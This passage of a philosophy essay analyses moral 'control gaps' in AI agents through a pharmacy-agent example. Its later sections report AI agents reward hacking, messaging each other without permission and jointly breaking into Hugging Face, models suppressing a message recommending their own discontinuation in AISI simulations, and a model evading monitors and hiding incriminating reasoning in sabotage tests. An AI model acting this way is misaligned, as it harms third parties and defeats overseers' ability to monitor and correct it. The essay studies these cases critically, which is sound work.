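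These cases are objectionable for somewhat different reasons. The school-bus case transfers risk to a vulnerable group. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face a greater risk than before, even if the total risk falls. The stop-sign case involves conduct that would be negligent in a human driver. It also suggests that the deaths have a common cause that the maker could remove.

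The pharmacy agent has both problems. It lowers most patients' chance of receiving the wrong drug from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, but it raises the chance that a patient's refusal of medicine is ignored from 10% to 100%. The patients who refuse bear this added risk, while almost all of the benefit goes to others. A pharmacist who decided never to read the notes would be negligent, even if she were unusually good at picking the right drug.

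A simple way to prevent this is to set a separate limit for each kind of wrong, at or below the human rate. The agent would then pass on wrong drugs (2 against 10) and fail on refusals (5 against 0.5). The reasons reading gives the same result.

Still, a rule that forbids any increase seems too rigid. A different agent might never send a wrong drug but miss 0.6 refusals per 100,000 orders, where pharmacists miss 0.5. Over a year, it would ignore 2 more refusals than pharmacists would but prevent 200 wrong-drug errors. Most people would probably allow this, perhaps with some extra protection for patients who refuse. The case against the original agent is much stronger because it almost completely fails to respond to one reason, and because that failure is easy to avoid.

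### Residual risk

Some risk, which engineers call residual risk, will remain after the enablers have done what they reasonably can. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) ask when society should tolerate it. They discuss robots that keep learning after deployment, which designers can never fully align with human values, and compare them to a playground. Some child will eventually fall, so the builder keeps the climbing frame low and the ground soft. He can't remove all the risk, but that doesn't make whatever risk he leaves acceptable.

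On their view, residual risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, but also on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be undone, and whether many minor risks could add up to a serious one. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair.
- It is justified. Even a low risk can be unfair if it falls entirely on one group. It matters who had the power to accept the risk, and who can get protection or redress.
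- The assessment can change. Van Lier and colleagues mention children who burned themselves on playground equipment because summers have become hotter. The equipment was the same as before, but it was no longer safe.

The justification condition separates what is acceptable from what people accept. Following Taebi, van Lier and colleagues point out that people may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Liu's findings about tolerance for automated cars are therefore evidence of what people accept, and can't settle the moral question alone. A patient who refuses her medicine has probably never heard that the agent ignores notes, so she can hardly have agreed to it.

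The pharmacy example shows why review is needed. Suppose refusals become more common, at r per 100,000 orders, while everything else stays the same. The agent's total is then 2 + r, and the pharmacists' is 10 + 0.1r. The agent loses its advantage once r passes about 8.9, which is less than double the present rate. Even if nobody had changed the agent's code, the conclusion of a study that was accurate when the company approved the agent would no longer hold.

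Van Lier and colleagues report that Article 9(5) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. If a similar rule applied to the pharmacy agent, the company would have to assess the risk to patients who refuse, even if the overall risk were acceptable. But the Act does not fully specify what makes a risk acceptable, and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology deliberately leaves the tolerable level to organisations, regulators and the norms of each sector.

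The three conditions don't yield a number either. Van Lier and colleagues propose that a group of experts and stakeholders assess the risks in each setting where a robot will work. This seems sensible, although the group's members could still disagree about how much a missed refusal matters.

### Many similar decisions

A risk that looks negligible in one decision can look serious across a million. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this changes how machines should choose. She distinguishes people who would have faced a single decision themselves, such as drivers, from those who can control many decisions at once, such as designers and regulators. In her view, if a machine acts on behalf of designers or regulators, its choices should be judged together.

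Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The team would save more people on average at Accident 2 (1.5), but many people would choose the certain rescue, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

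Now suppose that a designer has to fix the choice for 100 such cases, each independent of the others:

- Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people.
- Always choosing Accident 2 saves 100 × 0.5 × 3 = 150 people on average.

The riskier policy does worse only if the gamble succeeds in 33 or fewer of the hundred cases, which has about a 0.04% chance of happening. The cautious policy would therefore almost certainly lead to more deaths over the hundred cases, even though caution seemed reasonable in a single case.

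Thoma gives a similar example about driving. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills an average of 300 people and changing lanes kills 200.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the gamble is. If the chance of success at Accident 2 were only 34%, the gamble would still be better on average, saving 1.02 lives per case. But over 100 cases it would do worse than the certain rescue nearly half the time, and the designer would need roughly 27,000 cases to be 99% sure of doing better. So Thoma's argument applies more clearly to software that makes millions of decisions than to a rescue centre that faces such a choice twice a year.

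The pharmacy company is in the same position as her designers. A pharmacist who handles 20,000 repeat orders a year would miss a refusal about once in ten years, and could reasonably consider it a rare lapse. The agent's developers are choosing a policy that ignores about two refusals a week. They can't excuse this on the grounds that the chance is only 1 in 20,000 per order.

Even if the developers should look at the aggregate, it does not follow that they should go by total mistakes. In Thoma's examples, every life counts the same and all other morally relevant factors are equal, so adding up is uncontroversial. She also sets aside how a policy distributes risk between people, which is a large part of what is wrong with the pharmacy agent. Over a year, the company prevents 160 wrong-drug errors and ignores 90 more refusals than pharmacists would. Her argument shows that the company should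 consider both numbers, but not how it should weigh them against each other.

Thoma also admits that if we judge from the designers' position, machines will sometimes make choices that their users would reject even after careful thought, and governments and technology companies will gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. The alternative is to let machines copy the caution of individual users, which would almost certainly produce worse results overall. The designers' position seems more natural for control gaps, at least where a machine has only enablers, since the enablers decide how it will behave in every case.

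Finally, the calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Koopman and Widen point out that when every car in a fleet runs the same software, a bad update or a power cut that disables traffic lights can affect hundreds of cars at once. Similarly, the pharmacy's 40 wrong-drug errors a year might be spread through each year, or a faulty drug table might cause 400 in one afternoon every ten years. The rate per 100,000 orders is the same in both cases, but 400 patients in one afternoon could overwhelm the people who would have to warn and treat them. The enablers of such an agent therefore need a limit on how much can go wrong at once, as well as an acceptable average.

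## Gaps, mistakes and accidents

A control gap is a standing condition of an agent, whereas mistakes and accidents are events. The pharmacy's error rate describes how its agent behaves over many orders, but a patient who opens a packet of tablets she refused cares about her own order. An agent makes a mistake when it fails to do what it ought to do on a particular occasion. An accident is a harmful event that nobody intended, whether or not somebody is at fault.

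A gap is more of a standing condition, like the brittleness of a glass, which is there before anyone drops it. If the company starts its agent on Monday and the first order with a refusal arrives on Thursday, the agent makes its first mistake of this kind on Thursday but has had the gap since Monday. A gap need not last long, though. A drunk driver has one only while he is both drunk and driving.

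### The drunk driver and the sober driver

The two drivers whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare both have accidents. If we also let each of them get home safely, there are four cases:

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap** | The drunk driver hits a cyclist | The drunk driver gets home and hits nobody |
| **No gap** | The sun blinds the sober driver and she hits a cyclist | The sober driver gets home and hits nobody |

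The drunk driver who got home may have driven the same road in the same state as the one who hit the cyclist. Perhaps the only difference was that nobody was cycling there at the time. Someone who looks only at results will still group the two crashes together and the two safe journeys together.

Mistakes don't correspond exactly to either the rows or the columns. The drunk driver who got home may have run a red light at an empty junction, which is a mistake without an accident. Or he may have made no mistake, because nothing required a quick reaction. The sober driver might miss a red light once in twenty years, and that one lapse would not show that she has a gap.

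Whether the driver made a mistake when she hit the cyclist depends on whether she had time to respond. At 30 mph a car covers about 13.4 metres a second. If she came round a bend into low sun and the cyclist was 10 metres ahead, she could have done nothing. If she drove on for five seconds without being able to see, she covered 67 metres, and a careful driver would have slowed down. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mean the first kind of case, since they stipulate that she was neither negligent nor reckless.

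Her place in the table could also change over time. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that, under certain plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car instead of riding in an autonomous one will become like driving drunk instead of sober, and so impermissible. They think a ban on making and selling new ordinary cars would then also be justified, partly for the reasons people usually give for compulsory vaccination.

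If they are right, the sober driver could acquire a control gap on the risk reading because a safer way to travel has appeared, even though her eyesight, skill and care have stayed the same. This is less natural on the reasons reading. Alcohol impairs the drunk driver's response to a cyclist, but the sober driver would respond as well as she ever did, and we could criticise only her decision to drive.

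### When a harm comes from a gap

An agent can have a gap and be involved in a harm without the gap causing the harm. Suppose a rotten tree falls on the drunk driver's car and pushes it into a cyclist. The tree would have pushed a sober driver's car into the cyclist too, so the driver's drunkenness doesn't explain the injury.

We can't reliably test for this by asking whether the harm would have happened if the driver had not been drinking. Suppose he stayed in the pub for one more pint, and would otherwise have passed the tree ten minutes before it fell. Without the drink there would have been no injury, so the test gives the wrong answer.

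A Pennsylvania court dealt with a similar case in 1899, *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*. A storm had blown a tree onto a tram whose driver was breaking the speed limit. At the legal speed, the tram would not have been under the tree when it fell. The court thought this timing was mere chance and did not hold the speeding against the driver.

A better test keeps the time and place fixed and changes only the agent's control. It replaces the actual agent with one that has the control the actual agent should have had. If the harm would still have happened, it does not manifest the gap.

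It matters when the imagined agent takes over. If the drunk driver is doing 60 mph through a village and a sober driver takes the wheel five metres from a cyclist, she will hit the cyclist too. She should take over when the danger that later caused the harm first gave the driver a reason to act differently. In the village, that is well before the cyclist appears, because people often step or cycle into the street. In the tree case, there is no such point, unless the storm was so bad that a sober driver would have avoided the road.

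Some harms manifest a gap only in part. Suppose that both drivers are travelling at 30 mph and need 14 metres to brake, but the sober driver takes one second to react and the drunk driver takes one and a half. She needs about 27 metres to stop and he needs about 34. What happens when a cyclist falls off in front of them depends on the distance:

- At 40 metres, both drivers stop in time.
- At 30 metres, only the drunk driver hits the cyclist.
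- At 20 metres, both do. She has slowed to about 22 mph, but he hasn't started to brake.

In the last case, the drunk driver's gap doesn't explain why there was a collision, but it may explain why the cyclist died.

The pharmacy agent ignores about 100 refusals a year, and pharmacists would miss about 10 of them. If the agent is required to have the same level of control as pharmacists, meeting that requirement would have prevented about 90 of these mistakes, although nobody can say which 90. I would still attribute all 100 to the gap, because the agent failed to respond to the note every time. The company can say only that about 10 of the patients would have fared no better with a pharmacist. But if a patient gets the wrong tablets because the factory mislabelled the box, her case is like that of the falling tree.

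### Mistakes of aim and mistakes of means

The kind of mistake an agent makes may also indicate whether it has a moral shortfall. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) divide the mistakes of artificial moral agents into two kinds. An agent makes a mistake of intention when it is wrong about what it ought to do, either because it has the wrong goal or because it ignores a limit on how it may pursue the goal. An instrumental mistake is about the facts, such as a false belief or a failure to foresee a consequence. A household robot makes a mistake of intention if it cooks the cat for dinner, and an instrumental mistake if it serves bad fish because it believed the fish was fresh.

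Badea and Artus think mistakes of intention are hard to prevent because an agent can follow any rule in ways that its author would reject. They compare this to the flying wedge, an old American football tactic in which players linked arms in a V shape and charged down the field in front of the ball carrier. No rule forbade it, but it made the game dangerous and dull, so the authorities banned it. The enablers of an artificial agent can also add a rule after an unwelcome surprise, but somebody may already have been hurt.

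Instrumental mistakes can come from a control gap, even though it seems natural to say that only mistakes of intention point to a moral shortfall. The sober driver fits that natural view, since he had no wish to hit anyone and could not see the cyclist. But the drunk driver, the standard example of someone with a control gap, often makes instrumental mistakes too. He doesn't want to hit anyone either, but he misjudges how far away the cyclist is.

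One factual mistake is weak evidence of a control gap. A steady tendency to make such mistakes, as when a drunk man misjudges distances all evening, is much stronger evidence, at least when other people's safety depends on getting the facts right. A single mistake of intention is stronger evidence than a single factual mistake, because better information would not have prevented it.

One can therefore check what kind of mistake an agent has made by giving it the missing fact. Badea and Artus suggest a similar approach for research, in which programmers hard-code the facts an agent needs so that any remaining mistakes are mistakes of intention.

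The pharmacy agent lacks both a record of the refusal and a rule that a refusal blocks approval, so its mistake is not purely instrumental. If the developers added a coded field for refusals and filled it in correctly, but did not add the rule, the agent would presumably still approve the order. For the same reason, a developer could not close the gap just by giving the agent access to the notes.

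### Active failures and latent conditions

Accident researchers make a similar distinction between events and standing conditions. The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a nurse, and it usually has an immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or procedure writers have left in the system, sometimes years earlier. It may have no effect until it combines with an active failure or an unusual event.

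Reason's *Human Error* (1990) includes a case study of the ferry disaster that Pettit discussed. The ferry capsized just outside the Belgian harbour of Zeebrugge in 1987. It had left port with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin, which was an active failure. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, which was a latent condition. Captains had asked the company for such a light.

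Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give an example with much the same structure. The safety officers and managers of an industrial site fail to put certain safety measures in place, and a machine later breaks down and injures a worker. The operators who run the site day to day are involved in the accident, but the deficiency came from the safety officers and managers, who are the enablers. Bad management can also lead staff to make mistakes by leaving them short of supplies or under too much pressure. James Reason, too, would have looked for the cause higher in the organization than the people who made the last mistake.

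Control gaps differ from what Reason called latent conditions. An agent has a control gap only if its control is worse than it morally ought to be. Latent conditions involve no such standard. Reason thought that every complex system has them, and a hospital could have dozens and still be acceptably safe. They can also be almost anywhere, such as in a badly lit corridor or a confusing form, whereas a control gap belongs to an agent.

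A latent condition usually harms people only when something else also goes wrong. The missing light would have done no harm if the crewman had been awake. But an ordinary order with an ordinary note is enough for the pharmacy agent's gap to cause harm, and in the basic version of the case there is no operator who might catch the mistake.

Finally, Reason would count driving drunk as a violation, which is a kind of active failure, so the drunk driver's gap is not a latent condition in his sense. "Latent condition" is a reasonable comparison for many gaps that enablers create, but it does not mean the same thing as "control gap".

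### A low error rate and a single wrong

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that some harms that machines cause are blameless. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke take them to mean that if a machine's risk is low enough, we can dismiss the remaining harms as accidents. They use the example of an employee with a good record to argue that we would not say this about a person. If the employee wrongs someone, he is responsible, however rarely it happens.

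Machines may have to meet a higher standard than people, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks need not accept every machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. But this reply doesn't answer the main point, which doesn't depend on how strict the standard is. An employee who made a hundredth of the usual number of mistakes would still be responsible for the wrongs he did.

I think Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke are right that we can't tell from an error rate what kind of event occurred. In the improved pharmacy, a pharmacist reads every note and misses one refusal in ten, or about 10 a year. Suppose this rate is acceptable. One evening the pharmacist misses a refusal despite taking proper care. On another evening he reads the refusal, can't be bothered to cancel the order, and approves it. The company counts each as one missed refusal, but the second is plainly a wrong, however good the system's overall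 record is.

The comparison with the employee is weaker when the machine acts alone. The employee is a moral agent who could have responded to the reason and didn't. A minimal agent is exempt from blame, so the question is whether its enablers did anything wrong. The error rate matters because it measures the risk the enablers chose to impose on other people. If they took every reasonable step and the remaining risk was acceptable, they may have done nothing wrong in any single case.

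Even then, the rate does not guarantee that they are blameless. An engineer might know about a fault she could easily fix, and leave it because the average is good enough. She would still owe an explanation to the patient it harmed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could accept this and treat an acceptable level of risk as a reason to presume that a harm was blameless unless evidence about the particular case shows otherwise.

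### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

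The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, which the test's designers had not intended. These agents looked for another way to get a passing score. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the program that scored their work.

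The agents made an instrumental mistake. Within hours they found a shortcut that would have produced a pass, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject the shortcut. OpenAI ran no such check. If the agents had known this, they might never have attacked Hugging Face, but they would probably still have cheated.

The agents also made a more serious mistake, one of intention. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. The investigators had a program check between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood this, and found that agents often wrote that their actions were not intended. So they apparently recognized the reason to stop but failed to act on it. A few did respond to some extent. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another took part but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

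The attack also seems to show a control gap under the test above. An agent with enough control would have reported that it could not solve the task within the rules. If all the agents had done so, the attack would not have happened, even though OpenAI had failed to isolate them.

It is less clear how much we can infer from the number of participants. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal model, so they were more like repeated trials of one agent than 700 different agents that happened to share a flaw. Because repeated trials help rule out a fluke, their behaviour is better evidence of a standing deficiency in the model. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. If each had independently had a 1% chance of joining, we would expect about five to do so.

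But the agents influenced one another's decisions. They shared discoveries, gave one another assignments and urged one another on. One agent's breakthrough drew in hundreds of others within hours. Twenty-five of the 100 in the sample cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. Perhaps very few would have attacked Hugging Face if they had worked alone.

I don't think this removes the evidence for a gap, since a person who joins a burglary because his friends are doing it also responds badly to moral reasons. But this does affect what the deficiency is, because the model may be too willing to follow its peers rather than generally inclined to break into other companies' systems.

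Some of the evidence is less easily explained by agents imitating one another. The agent that set up the main message board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. This suggests that the models had a standing tendency to communicate without permission, although doing so is much less serious than attacking another company.

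OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and if there were 20,000, the 700 that took part were only 3.5%. But most of the others may never have found the message board, and so never faced the choice. Similarly, the pharmacy agent ignores every refusal, but only one order in 20,000 has one. A better reason for caution is that the 533 agents had already been communicating without permission. They may have had harder tasks or more time than the rest, which would have made them more likely to join.

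The findings also call for caution because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two models may share a flaw, or the situation may be one that would cause many models to misbehave. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

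According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. If training rewarded the model for passing impossible tasks by any means, it would probably behave similarly when working alone on other kinds of task. If the agents misbehaved only because they had impossible tasks, plenty of time and hundreds of peers to follow, changing those conditions might prevent most of the misbehaviour.

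## An agent's constitution and its circumstances

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that the moral control an agent has depends on its constitution, while the level it needs depends on context. An agent's constitution is its make-up, which fixes how it would behave across situations. Its circumstances are the conditions in which it works, such as its tasks, permissions, supervision and the other agents around it. In the Hugging Face incident, the impossible tasks and the many peers were part of the agents' circumstances rather than the model.

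Different enablers are usually responsible for an agent's constitution and its circumstances. Engineers and manufacturers determine a drone's constitution, while regulators decide where it may fly. A drone that drifts 20 metres in a gust may have enough control to fly over a wheat field but far too little to fly over a street market, so regulators might keep it away from built-up areas. Local governments shape the circumstances of cars through the roads they build, and competition agencies shape those of companies through the markets they regulate.

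This means that a gap can open while the agent stays exactly the same. Let C be the control an agent has and R the level it needs, so that it has a gap whenever C < R. Anything that raises R can then open a gap, and the pharmacy company could raise it in several ways:

- It could give the agent new permissions. At first the agent only drafts approvals, and a pharmacist has to sign each one. Later the company lets it send orders out itself.
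- It could remove a supervisor. A pharmacist used to look at every order that carried a note, but she retires and nobody replaces her.
- It could add new tasks. The agent starts with orders that patients have just requested, so hardly any carry a refusal. The company then adds automatic renewals, which go out unless somebody stops them.

If the developers reran their old tests on the agent in any of these cases, they would get the old results.

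The formula is slightly too simple, because circumstances also seem to affect C. A car's camera picks up less in fog, so the car responds to fewer cyclists. If a constitution fixes how the car would behave in every kind of weather, its poor performance in fog was already part of its constitution, and the fog only made that part matter. This description is clearer than saying that the car's control has dropped, and it treats control as a disposition.

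### Extrinsic and masked dispositions

A disposition is a property, like fragility, that a thing shows only under certain conditions. Philosophers long tended to assume that dispositions are intrinsic, so that two perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature must share all of them. Jennifer McKitrick argued against this in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). One of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses this power, although the key itself has not changed.

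A control gap is extrinsic by McKitrick's test. Suppose the company runs two copies of its agent, one handling orders that patients have just requested and the other handling automatic renewals. If no refusals ever reach the copy that handles requests, it has all the control its work calls for, while its duplicate has a gap. Both copies are insensitive to refusals, and this insensitivity is intrinsic, since either copy would approve an order despite a patient's note refusing it. An engineer could discover the insensitivity by studying the code, but she could not tell whether it amounts to a gap without also knowing what kind of orders the agent gets.

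Surroundings can also hide a disposition without removing it. In Mark Johnston's example, a fragile glass with packing inside it wouldn't break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. The packing masks its fragility. Similarly, a pharmacist who cancels the agent's wrong approvals masks its insensitivity to refusals, which is present before she retires as well as after.

C. B. Martin described a different way to keep a disposition from showing, which he called a fink. For example, a live wire could have a device that cuts the current the instant anyone touches it. The wire never shocks anyone because it stops being live when touched. The pharmacy could do something similar with a router that sends any order that has a note to another program. The difference matters to anyone investigating the agent. If a pharmacist masks the agent's failures, the records will show a long list of approvals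 that she cancelled. With the router, the records will show no such failures because the agent never decides on an order that has a note.

Fischer and Ravizza's advice to hold the mechanism fixed gives a sensible result here. We can ignore the pharmacist, as they ignored the device in the courier's brain, and ask what the agent would do with various notes. But they admit that they have no general account of when two mechanisms are the same, and they rely on intuition to decide. Intuition works well enough for a courier, but it's less helpful for software whose owners can swap its parts every week.

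### The dispute over character and situation

Philosophers have had a related dispute about people. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment in which 40 theology students walked to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Some of the students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

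Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments produced swings of a similar size. In the standard version, 65% of participants continued to the highest level of what they believed were electric shocks. The share who continued to the end fell to 10% when two apparent fellow participants refused to go on, and rose to 92.5% when an apparent fellow participant worked the switch and the real participant only assisted.

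Gilbert Harman concluded in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. We call a student callous for hurrying past a man in a doorway who seems to need help, when almost anyone in that much of a hurry would have done the same. John Doris took a more moderate view in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepts that people have local traits, which are stable within a narrow kind of situation, but doubts that these usually add up to general honesty or compassion.

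Critics such as Gopal Sreenivasan and Rachana Kamtekar replied that the experiments show less than this. The participant may not see a plain test of compassion where the experimenter does. The student who was running late had promised to help the experimenter, and Darley and Batson themselves thought he might be torn rather than callous.

Another reply, a statistical one, is that average behavior is much more predictable than single acts. In a large study of schoolchildren in the 1920s, Hartshorne and May found that honesty in one kind of test correlated with honesty in another at only about 0.23. If r is the correlation between single tests, and all the tests are alike, the correlation between the averages of two sets of k tests is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.23 and k = 20, this comes to about 0.86. So a child's average over twenty acts is a good predictor of her average over the next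 twenty, even though one act is a poor predictor of the next.

This reply is less reassuring for artificial agents, because an average can hide the one situation that matters. The pharmacy agent would average an excellent score on 20 ordinary orders and again on the next 20. Doris's idea of local traits describes the agent rather well.

Such disputes should be easier to settle for language models than for people. Darley and Batson couldn't send the same student past the same man twice, but researchers can run a model thousands of times from a fresh start. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensity Inference*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They put 23 models through 11 simulated situations and varied 12 features of the surroundings independently, collecting over 600,000 samples. In one situation, an assistant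 sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The features included whether the model had a stated goal, whether humans would review its actions, and the date.

According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, giving a model an explicit goal and implying that the humans had different aims from its own each changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. An increase of that size takes a rate of 2% to about 3%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. Telling the model not to do things that humans would disapprove of also had a large effect.

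These results give some support to both Harman and his critics. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to conflicting goals, and individual models varied a lot, so a situation's effect depends partly on the agent.

The study doesn't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first tests and changed them until some appeared. Changing tests this way can also make a feature seem to cause misbehaviour when it doesn't. If a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably decline even if the threat had no effect, because she picked a version that happened to produce a lot of it. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen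 models.

### Where a language-model agent ends

Järviniemi and colleagues count the system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, as part of its environment. A manager at the pharmacy company might disagree. If a colleague deleted the line "never approve an order that the patient has refused", she would probably say that he had changed the agent. There are at least four places to draw the boundary:

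- Around the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. This suits a developer, who can change the weights but may not know where customers will use them. However, weights do nothing without settings and some text to respond to. On this view, when a higher temperature made DeepSeek V3.1 break the insider-trading rules ten times as often, only its circumstances had changed.
- Around the weights, settings and instructions. This is close to what a customer thinks of as "the assistant", and it makes the deleted line a change of constitution.
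- Around memory and tools as well. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if he relies on it as other people rely on memory. Similarly, a file that an agent consults before every decision could be part of the agent. Its constitution would then change as the file filled up, even if no enabler edited anything.
- Around the whole deployed system, with its monitors and human checkers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks come close to this when they treat a semi-autonomous machine and its operators as one system that should emulate moral control.

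*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) distinguishes the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to achieve them, and allows the two to overlap to any degree. So the pharmacy company could be the entity, and the system could consist of the agent, its monitors and the pharmacist. This describes well who is using what, but it leaves open which parts of the system make up the agent.

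As a rough test, a component is part of the agent's constitution if it helps to produce a decision, and part of its circumstances if it only acts on the decision afterwards. A tool that reads free-text notes for the agent works more or less like an eye, so it is part of the constitution. A pharmacist who cancels approvals is part of the circumstances. Some components do both, such as a monitor that blocks an action and sends the agent a warning that affects what it does next.

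OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly separates the model from its safeguards. OpenAI ran its basic safety tests without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. The card separately describes the monitors that watch Astra at work inside the company and alert people who can stop it. This separation seems right for a developer that wants to know what will happen if a monitor fails, but a customer who never uses the model without its safeguards may care more about how the two work together.

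The choice of boundary matters less to patients than it may seem. Suppose an agent and its pharmacist together miss 2 refusals in 100. We can say that the combined system has a lot of control, or that the agent has little control and, thanks to the pharmacist, needs little. Patients face the same risk either way. The choice does change how we describe what happens when the pharmacist leaves, since on the widest boundary the old agent no longer exists, while on the narrower ones it has lost a supervisor.

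A company shouldn't move the boundary between an agent and its circumstances to suit itself. If it counts the pharmacist as part of the agent when it advertises a 2% failure rate, it can't exclude her when a patient complains and then say that the agent worked as designed. Someone who wants to know how an agent would behave in a new workplace should leave out whatever won't move there with it.

### Two agents in two settings

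Even with a fixed boundary, it may be impossible to say how much of a bad result comes from the agent and how much from its circumstances. Suppose the pharmacy company can choose between two agents, A and B, and can run either of them alone or with a pharmacist whose only job is to compare each approval with the patient's note. Because this is all she does, she catches 98% of the refusals that the agent has ignored. These are the (invented) numbers of ignored refusals per 100 refusal notes:

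| | Alone | With a pharmacist checking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 2 |
| Agent B | 10 | 0.2 |

Since about 100 orders a year carry a refusal, agent B with a pharmacist would ignore one refusal every five years.

Replacing A with B prevents 90 ignored refusals if the agent works alone, but only 1.8 if a pharmacist is checking. Going from A alone to B with a pharmacist prevents 99.8. If the company replaces the agent first, the new agent seems to account for 90 of these and the pharmacist for 9.8. If it hires the pharmacist first, she seems to account for 98 and the new agent for 1.8. The agent's share of the improvement is therefore about 90% or about 2%, depending on which change comes first, although the final result is the same.

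The biologist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environments in 1974. If two men each build part of a wall, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how many of the bricks are due to each man.

One way to force a split is to average over both orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does. This gives the agent 45.9 and the pharmacist 53.9. Another is to use ratios. Replacing A with B always divides the failures by 10, and adding the pharmacist always divides them by 50, so on a logarithmic scale the agent gets about 37% of the credit in either order. Both methods are consistent, but they give different splits, and nothing about the pharmacy makes one of them correct. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds, which give another answer. With a pharmacist, switching from A to B divides the odds of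 an ignored refusal by about 10. Without one, the reduction has no finite value, because A never gets a refusal right.

AISI found that, on average, about half of the changes in the models' behaviour came from features that affect what a model could gain by misbehaving, such as a threat to replace it. The other half came from features such as the date or the wording of instructions. AISI calls the size of the difference between the two shares "somewhat arbitrary", because a different list of features could have produced a different split.

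The company can make a good decision without shares. B ignores fewer refusals than A in both settings, so B is the better agent for this job if the two cost the same. If the company has A working alone and can afford only one change, hiring the pharmacist prevents 98 ignored refusals and buying B prevents 90.

It can also compare how much each agent depends on its supervisor. Suppose that the pharmacist is away for one order in ten, at random:

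- Agent A then ignores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 refusals per 100.
- Agent B ignores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18.

With this more realistic pharmacist, switching to B prevents 10.6 ignored refusals rather than 1.8. A company that looked only at the perfect-attendance column would badly underestimate the benefit of switching.

Sometimes no agent is best in every circumstance. An agent C might ignore only 8 refusals when it works alone, the fewest of the three agents, but attach such a confident summary to each order that the pharmacist catches only half of its mistakes. With her help, C would still ignore 4, the most of the three.

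Real monitors may face the same difficulty. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These results suggest that a monitor's success rate with one model may not carry over to the next. They don't show that Astra would try to evade monitoring unprompted, because they come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so.

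### Three OpenAI models in simulations

AISI has compared real models much as one could compare A and B. It published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* on 28 September 2026. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. AISI gave the models a security test and checked whether they attacked targets outside its scope. The test was simulated, so no live systems were at risk. AISI tested Astra before its public release and switched off its cyber classifiers, filters that normally block such activity.

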